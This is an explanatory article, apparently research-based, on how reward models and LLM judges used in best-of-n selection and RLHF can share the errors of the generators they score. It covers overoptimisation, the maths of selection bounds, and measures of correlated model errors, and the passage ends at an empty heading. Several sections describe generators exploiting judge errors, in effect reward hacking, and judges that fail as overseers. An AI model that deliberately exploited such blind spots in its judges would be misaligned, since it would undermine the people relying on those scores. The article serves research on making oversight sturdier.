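# Training a judge that does not share the errors of the model it judges

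## Generators, judges and the problem of shared mistakes

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it learned from a large amount of text. Its answers to the same question therefore vary, and some are better than others. To take advantage of this, developers have one model, the generator, produce several candidate answers and a second program, the judge, score them. They then keep only the good ones.

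A single training run can require millions of scores, so the judge is usually software rather than a person, and very often a language model. It may also be closely related to the generator. Both may have been trained from the same base model (a general-purpose model not yet trained for a particular job), and the judge may have learned from answers that the generator wrote. Such a judge may give high scores to the same kinds of bad answer that the generator tends to produce, which is the simplest form of shared error.

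A candidate's target quality is how good it is by the standard people care about. The judge's score is an estimate of that quality, and the difference between the two is judge error. Every judge has some error, but it becomes a problem when it correlates with the generator's tendencies instead of being random.

### Two ways to use a score

The simpler use is best-of-n, in which the generator answers one prompt n times, the judge scores each answer, and the user receives the top one. The generator does not change. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use their extra computing power for techniques like this. In a variant called rejection sampling, the developer collects the winning answers to many prompts and trains the generator to imitate them. Successful recipes draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

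Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as a reward. The generator answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated generator then answers the next batch. When the judge has learned from human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

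The loop can run for thousands or even millions of batches, so the generator may drift a long way from where it began, and developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity that training maximises as

reward = judge's score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

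The logarithm is zero when training has left an answer as likely as before, and it grows as the answer becomes more likely. β sets how large the penalty is for a given increase. The average of the logarithm over the generator's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers usually use to measure how strongly a generator has been optimised.

A judge's mistake does more harm in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. In best-of-n, one user gets a worse answer. If the judge errs in the same direction throughout a training run, the generator learns the error and keeps making it after training, when no judge is present.

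### Making a reward model

The standard purpose-built judge is the reward model, a language model retrained to output a number instead of text. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes how to build one from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion weights. A new layer that outputs a single number replaces the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. The new layer starts with random weights, so its output is meaningless at first.

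Preference pairs give it a meaning. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label saying which is better. To learn from such labels, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and most use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers, it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

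In words, the chance that A wins depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95 per cent. Training then adjusts the model's weights to shrink the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is small when the model already ranks a pair as the labeller did and large when it confidently ranks the pair the other way. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Most developers make a single pass through the data because they fear the model will memorise it, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges, found that a second pass sometimes helped.

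This loss has no term for whether an answer is true. The score is a learned preference signal, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, and not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. If labellers preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a reward model that scores the fluent one higher has correctly learned their preference.

The score has no fixed zero either, because adding the same constant to both answers' scores leaves the formula unchanged. That constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. This does not affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes judge error hard to measure, because subtracting quality from score requires a common scale.

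The generator's family can influence a reward model at every stage of this recipe. The reward model starts from some base model's weights. A generator wrote the answers in the preference pairs, and Lambert reports that developers commonly assume the best pairs are on-policy, meaning they come from the generator being trained. The labels also often come from a language model instead of a person.

### Prompted judges and written tests

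A developer can also skip the preference pairs and ask an existing language model for a verdict. With the best-known prompt of this kind, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the model compares two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, briefly explains its reasoning, and then declares A, B or a tie. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length, so its designers evidently expected both to sway the verdict. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to trail reward models on tests of judging. The margin was already modest in 2025. On RewardBench 2, where most tasks require picking the one good answer out of four, Malik and colleagues put the best reward model at 84.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, at 79.5.

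A prompted judge still relies on a learned criterion, because even if the prompt contains the word "accuracy", the model's weights determine what the judge counts as accurate.

With a written rule or test, someone states the criterion and a program applies it. The program might check whether code passes a set of tests, whether a final number matches the known answer, or whether a reply avoids the letter u. The last example comes from RewardBench 2. A few lines of code can check this constraint without error, but on the benchmark's tasks of this kind, the top-ranked reward model picked the compliant reply out of four 66.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

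Developers now train models directly on such checks in mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Trained verifiers and rubrics are hybrids. A trained verifier is a model that learns from labels of "correct" or "incorrect" rather than "better" or "worse", and a rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model usually applies.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

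Overoptimisation occurs when raising a judge's score further no longer raises target quality, or lowers it. In the classic measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised generators against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the rate at which the judge's errors reduce that gain. Quality therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak came later.

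More preference data also moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference pairs and K the allowed KL divergence. The log M term arises because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n with n up to 8,192, the peaks fitted the predicted curve closely. The square root of log M grows by about 40 per cent between their smallest dataset, 600 pairs, and their largest, 300,000.

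Both experiments measure "true" quality by the score of another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model and the small judge err in the same way, the experiment counts their shared error as quality. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility, listing correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human labels.

### The argument against learned judges

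All this suggests an argument for distrusting learned judges wherever their scores decide which answers survive. It has four premises:

1. Selection passes on whatever faults the judge cannot see.
2. A judge that learned from the generator's relatives or data tends to miss the generator's own faults.
3. The known ways of separating the two leave some shared error.
4. Criteria written by hand avoid the inheritance.

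If the premises hold, nobody can fully trust learned criteria for selection. Each premise is disputed, and so is how much the conclusion matters in practice, since a judge that can't be fully trusted can still be the best one available.

Suppose a generator makes a certain mistake in 80 per cent of its answers, and a judge picks one answer from ten. A judge that always detects the mistake returns a faulty answer only when all ten are faulty, which happens about 11 per cent of the time. A judge that cannot detect it returns a faulty answer 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as without selection, provided that the mistake is unrelated to anything the judge does detect. A judge that strongly favours the mistake, perhaps because it makes answers sound more confident, returns a faulty answer almost every time. A defender of learned judges can therefore reply that merely failing to detect a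 mistake does not make it more common, and that selection meanwhile improves everything else about the answers.

Gao and colleagues work out a case that supports the defender, in which judge error is random noise, independent of quality, and both are normally distributed. The real share of any gain in score is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Half the gain is real if the two variances are equal, and harder selection always helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) adds that only error that varies between answers to the same prompt can affect which one is chosen, because error common to all of them cancels out. Under the paper's assumptions about how the varying error is distributed, the expected loss of quality has a ceiling that grows with the square root of log n, where n is the number of candidates.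 Going from 4 candidates to 64 therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.7. The ceiling can still be high if the varying error is large to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model resembles the model it started from. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat others ten times their size at judging mathematical answers. If strengths carry over, weaknesses may too. Yet the same team's training experiments seem to favour a reward model that started from the same model as the generator. The team used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train a single generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Reward models that had started from a different model from the generator's often failed to improve it, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark. Best-of-16, which the team tried with 113 reward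 models, did not show this problem, and benchmark scores correlated with results at 0.87.

This result is evidence against picking a judge from another model family, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The outside judges included some built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same base model as the Tulu generator, so those judges were related to the generator too. The team also measured how well the generator did on standard tests after training, and a related judge could improve those results while still sharing the generator's blind spots.

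One remedy for overoptimisation is to keep retraining the judge on fresh answers as the generator changes. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed, but improvement tailed off after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained under every design they tried. These results could mean that retraining cannot remove the last of the gap, or that the gap was still closing. The experiments used a generator of only 410 million parameters and judges of 70 and 160 million.

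Another remedy is to average the scores of a panel of judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that averaging does not remove an error shared by the whole panel, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores alone, however closely the judges agree. Detecting it requires an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel. Without one, there is no way to tell whether the shared error is serious or negligible.

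A program can check some hand-written criteria. One that searches a reply for the letter u is unrelated to any generator, but it checks only for that letter. When Malik and colleagues built their test of precise instructions, they still had to look through the examples by hand to make sure that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer. Many criteria are also too loose for a program to check. If a criterion is that an explanation should be clear, someone has to judge whether it is, and if a language model does the judging, its relation to the generator matters again.

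## What it means for a judge to share the generator's errors

A judge related to the generator can be wrong about its answers in several ways, and only some of them affect which answer wins. Afrin and Shihab separate them by splitting the score into three parts:

score = target quality + prompt offset + response error

The prompt offset is the judge's average error over all the answers the generator might give to a prompt. The response error is the judge's error on one answer minus the prompt offset, so it averages zero over the same answers. Suppose a judge overrates answers to a chemistry question by 2 points on average, and overrates one answer with an invented citation by 5. The offset is 2, and that answer's response error is 3.

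### Why the offset cancels

The prompt offset, however large, cannot change which candidate wins in best-of-n, because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. It does not change the optimal generator in reinforcement learning either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal generator if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal generator gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). An offset multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

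Suppose a judge adds half a point to every answer from one generator, perhaps because of its phrasing. Best-of-n among that generator's answers still returns the same winner, but a comparison between generators can be wrong. If this generator's answers average 7.0 in quality and a rival's average 7.3, the judge gives them average scores of 7.5 and 7.3 and ranks the worse generator first.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a real reversal of this kind when comparing two customer-service agents on 155 tasks. The benchmark's reward put one agent nine points ahead, but one of the judges put the other ahead because that judge penalised a procedural habit that the reward ignores. If an agent has such a habit in every conversation, the penalty lowers all of its scores equally and does not affect the choice among that agent's own attempts.

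Whether a judge's preference is an offset or a response error depends on the pool of candidates. If the judge adds half a point for numbered lists, the bonus is an offset when every candidate is a numbered list and a response error when only some are. A bonus that all of one generator's candidates receive is harmless when they are compared only with each other, but it becomes an error that can decide the winner if a developer pools them with another generator's candidates that don't receive it.

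### Independent of what?

Defining a judge that shares the generator's errors as one with high response error on answers with the generator's usual faults is too broad, because a judge that flips a coin would then share every generator's errors. Its scores are unrelated to any generator, but it gives bad answers the same average score as good ones, so it overrates the bad ones relative to their quality.

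A judge shares a generator's error if it overrates answers with that generator's characteristic faults more than it overrates equally bad answers with other faults. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, applies a test of this kind. Each model judged wrong answers from all six models in the study without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for some judges being more lenient overall and some generators making mistakes that are easier to accept. After these adjustments, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when it had written the answer itself.

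The coin passes this test because it accepts wrong answers equally often, whatever their source, but best-of-n with a coin just returns a random candidate. A perfect judge also passes, because it has no response error, and best-of-n with it always returns the best candidate. The two judges are equally independent of the generator but differ greatly in usefulness.

A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the generator can be worse than selecting answers at random. Suppose both models learned in training to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the generator still answers "Canberra" one time in five. The judge accepts "Sydney" and rejects "Canberra", so selection removes the correct answers. Selecting by coin flip would have kept the share of correct answers at one in five, on average.

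It is less clear whether a judge shares the generator's errors when it only scores the generator's style highly. If every candidate has the style, the preference raises all the scores equally and doesn't change which candidate is selected. If only some have it, and it is unrelated to quality, the preference adds noise and reduces the benefit of selection. But if the generator writes most confidently when it is making things up, a judge that rewards confidence will select for fabrication even if it has learned no false facts. The test would count this as shared error, and I think rightly, since selection depends only on the scores.

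So independence has value only together with accuracy, and a developer has to ask how much accuracy it buys.

### A worked example with accept and reject

Take a generator that is right 60 per cent of the time and a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers. Of 100 answers, 60 are right and the judge accepts 54 of them. The outcome then depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers it also accepts:

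| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 54 of 62, or 87% |
| 60% | 24 | 54 of 78, or 69% |
| 90% | 36 | 54 of 90, or 60% |

In the last row the judge has no effect on quality, because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, filtering would make the results worse. This can happen when real models check their own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that a model judged its own derivations sound an order of magnitude more often than an independent checker did, which made self-checking a net loss.

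*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's own accuracy. In the table, it is 27 points, 9 points and zero. Verifier gain is the improvement when the generator can keep trying, without limit, until the judge accepts an answer. In experiments with 144 pairs of models, it predicted the actual improvement better when the generator had ten attempts than when it had three.

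They also found that a judge's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of its gain. For example, if a generator is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate and adds nothing. A judge that accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones is only 81 per cent accurate, but about 99 per cent of the answers it accepts are right.

By the same arithmetic, a related judge can be better than an unrelated one. With the earlier generator, which is right 60 per cent of the time, an unrelated but weak judge might accept 60 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, so that 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A strong judge from the generator's own family that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises that figure to 82 per cent. The related judge is still the better choice, even though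 some of the wrong answers it accepts may well reflect errors it shares with the generator.

These figures are averages over questions, and the results are much worse on hard ones. Where the generator is right only 5 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones passes about 4 wrong answers for every right one. More attempts do not help, because each accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling in programming. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked it against a more thorough set. Many weaker models, even with unlimited retries, could not match a single attempt by a strong model. When wrong code that passed the standard tests was penalised, the best number of attempts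 was often below ten. The judge in this study was a set of tests written by people, so the ceiling applies to any judge that accepts wrong answers, learned or not.

### How search finds the fault

Best-of-n adds a further problem, because it returns the candidate with the highest score instead of any candidate that is good enough. Suppose 5 per cent of a generator's answers contain a fault that the judge overrates. The chance that at least one of n answers has it is

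1 − 0.95ⁿ

or 19 per cent for 4 answers and 96 per cent for 64. If the judge scores the fault above everything else, these are also the chances that the user receives a faulty answer. Say the fault costs one point of quality, the judge gives it a two-point bonus, and the answers are otherwise equal. A randomly chosen answer then loses 0.05 points on average, the best of 4 loses 0.19, and the best of 64 loses 0.96. Selection has made a rare fault nearly universal.

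An ordinary test of the judge could easily miss the errors it shares with the generator, since the judge is right about 95 per cent of the answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent of the generator's answers by score. It also proves that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. A defect in the top thousandth would hardly show with 32 candidates but would dominate with several thousand.

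Evidence from the same paper suggests that this does not happen often with real judges. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one programming benchmark. In four of them, selecting from 32 candidates was clearly harmful, lowering correctness by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with the best setting. For three of those four, the best setting was a single answer with no selection. The result is reassuring for small n, but by the paper's own argument it cannot rule out rarer faults that only a larger search would reach.

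### How much can a fixed judge cost?

The ceiling on quality loss that Afrin and Shihab prove has a counterpart for overstatement. For one judge choosing among K candidates, the two bounds are

expected overstatement ≤ prompt offset + √(2v log K)

expected quality loss ≤ 2√(2v log K)

The overstatement is the winner's score minus its quality. The quality loss is the best candidate's quality minus the winner's. K is the number of candidates, the n in best-of-n, and v measures the spread of response errors, which is their variance if they follow a bell curve. If such errors have a standard deviation of one point, the upper bound on quality loss is 3.3 points with 4 candidates and 5.8 with 64. Halving the standard deviation halves both bounds, while halving the number of candidates lowers them only to 2.4 and 5.3.

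The proof is short. Call the winner W and the best candidate B. Since W won, quality(W) + error(W) is at least quality(B) + error(B), and rearranging gives

quality(B) − quality(W) ≤ error(W) − error(B)

The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and the smallest error in the pool. To bound the largest, pick any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest error is no more than the sum of the exponentials of t times each error. By assumption, each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2), so the whole sum averages at most K times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

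expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The same argument bounds the smallest error from below, which accounts for the factor of two.

Both ceilings are loose. In simulations with bell-curve errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its ceiling, and average quality loss never exceeded 12 per cent of its own. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the exact average overstatement for the bell-curve case as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the judge's error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from real quality, and m is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the judge overstates the winner's quality by an average of about 0.7 points with 4 candidates and 1.7 with 64.

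The top-scoring candidate tends to be worse than its score even when the judge's error is pure noise, unrelated to the generator. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes this as regression to the mean, since the top-scoring candidate is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The gap is therefore not evidence that the judge shares the generator's errors.

### Where the guarantee stops

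The proof assumes that response errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. If large errors are more common, longer searches increasingly find answers that scored highest only because of error. Gui and colleagues work out what happens as n grows when error is independent of quality. With bell-curve errors, the quality of the selected answer keeps rising towards the best the generator can do. With the somewhat fatter tails of a Laplace distribution, it levels off, and with very fat tails it eventually falls back to the average of unselected answers.

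*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some generators can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from, even with a KL penalty. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails.

Light tails offer less protection when error depends on quality, as shared error does. Gui and colleagues show that if a judge's errors vary most on the worst answers, best-of-n can do worse than random choice even when every error follows a bell curve. In one simulated failure, the judge's ranking accuracy was still 0.83. The two-point bonus in the earlier example also satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption, because it never exceeds two points, yet the best of 64 was worse than a random pick. These results are consistent with the ceiling,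 which limits how far the winner can fall below the best candidate but does not guarantee that selection beats random choice.

The other assumption is that the candidates come from a fixed distribution, and training the generator against the judge breaks it. In the example, the fault appears in 5 per cent of answers, so the judge's average error is 0.1 points. Training rewards the fault until every answer has it, which raises the average error to 2 points. The prompt offset is by definition the average error, so it now accounts for the judge's whole error on every answer. The response error is therefore zero, and so is the ceiling on quality loss. This ceiling is correct, because the judge does no harm by choosing among answers that are all faulty. A clean best-of-n result on a trained generator is therefore little evidence of whether the judge damaged the generator during training.

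Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything that came before. They note that repeated training can violate this condition. Li found some evidence that error rates change with the generator by holding the judges fixed and comparing successive versions of coding agents. Correcting a judge's verdicts on a new version using error rates measured on the old one raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, judges accepted failed patches from more capable configurations more often. Nobody had trained these agents against these judges, so if anything I would expect larger shifts in reinforcement learning.

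### A good overall correlation can hide poor choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. Average answer quality varies from prompt to prompt, and tracking those differences raises the correlation even though it doesn't help the judge choose among answers to the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. It captured 21.0 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring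 over random choice, a measure Landesberg calls recovery. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores.

Much of the loss came from ties. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to 67 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When it ties, the judge is like the coin, independent of the generator's faults but unable to help avoid them. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent and recovery rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Direct comparison does not always help, though. It did worse than separate scores in small tests that compared all four candidates with one another. Recalibrating the scores cannot help if it preserves their order. It raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average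 but left recovery almost unchanged.

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

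The overall correlation overstated every judge's ability to choose, though the better judges still recovered a good deal. The gap can be much wider when all the candidates come from one generator, which is the usual setting for best-of-n. In a pilot with one generator and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2 per cent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

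Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest judge in the table, had also written three of the four candidates for each prompt. Shared errors could explain its poor performance as a judge, but so could Llama being the least capable of the five models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing how it judged equally bad answers from other models.

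## How shared error is measured, and how much there is

To tell shared error from plain weakness, researchers have to compare the two models' mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor way to do this because good models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two unrelated models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, they are both right on 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they are right or wrong together on 82 per cent. If each is right only half the time, that figure is 50 per cent.

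### From agreement to CAPA

Robert Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this in 2020, when they compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Their measure, error consistency, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, and "observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. Models whose errors are unrelated score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1.

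Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fix this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It has the same form but counts only identical answers, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of just its top choice:

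observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The sum runs over the options o of a question, and p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected term assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Because the measure uses probabilities, two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options no longer count as opposites.

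Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler figure. Of the questions that both models get wrong, they count the share on which both give the same wrong answer. The measures can disagree sharply. Take 1,000 questions with four options each, and two models that are each right on 900 and always fully confident:

| Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA | Agreement when both wrong |
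|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong does not measure how often they are wrong together. If two models each miss 100 questions, but only 10 of those are the same questions, they score 1.00 on this measure as long as they give the same wrong answer to all 10. Each would still make a useful judge of the other, because it is right on 90 of the questions the other misses. If they instead have 60 missed questions in common and pick their wrong answers independently, they score about what chance would give, even though each gets most of the other's missed questions wrong too.

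Tieman and Markou (2026) combine the two aspects in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by dividing the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. That gives 0.05 for the pair with 10 identical mistakes, 0.14 for the pair with 20 and 0.36 for the pair with 50.

### How much the mistakes overlap

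Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13 per cent. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent for random choice. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5 per cent of pairs on the second shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

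Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on Helm when two models came from the same company. A shared base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data record, added 7.6 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement that remains without them. For two Hugging Face models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures, the fitted agreement rate was still about 40 per cent. On Helm, predicted agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

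Recent models still share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families (0.53 against 0.46 on the mix, and 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro).

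Multiple-choice tests may hide some of the overlap, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly. Chen gave a large pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with answer options and without. There were 10 questions that no model got right when the models had to write their own answers, and none when they were given options.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails together, either. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them err independently. All three could fail together on a quarter of questions, or on none.

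The highest published correlations are hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. But forecasters who face the same events will have related errors even if they share no false beliefs. Two who answered "50 per cent" to everything, for example, would have identical errors. The human range also comes from a different study, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

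### How often two models accept the same falsehood

For a developer, the useful number is how often the judge accepts a false claim that the generator also accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and split it exactly into two parts:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the overlap that unrelated models would have. If both models accept 20 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, false agreement is 9.8 per cent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2 per cent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

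Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims, and read the verdicts with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing the two families. Both models in each pair judged fixed claims, and a judge reading answers that the generator wrote might share more of its errors.

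### Do judges favour models that make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA between judge and model. Each judge marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the solution.

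The marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation must reflect real ability, since a model that resembles a capable judge is likely to be capable itself. After controlling for the models' multiple-choice accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and all remained statistically significant. Similarity therefore accounts for roughly 12 to 42 per cent (the squared correlations) of the variation in marks that accuracy does not explain. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version.

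The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy as a stand-in for the quality of the written answers that the judges read. Goel and colleagues also note that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Kim and colleagues show a mechanism by which shared mistakes turn into inflated marks. Their judge simply treats its own answers as the answer key. It wrongly credits a model for every mistake the two share, and wrongly penalises it wherever the model is right and the judge is not:

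judged accuracy = true accuracy + shared wrong answers − right answers that the judge gets wrong

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. A weaker model is right on 60 questions, including 5 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 10 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 65. A stronger model is right on 90, including 13 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 5 wrong answers, so it scores 82. On the leaderboards, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that reads the candidate's reasoning could do better than this one, which compares only final answers.

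### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

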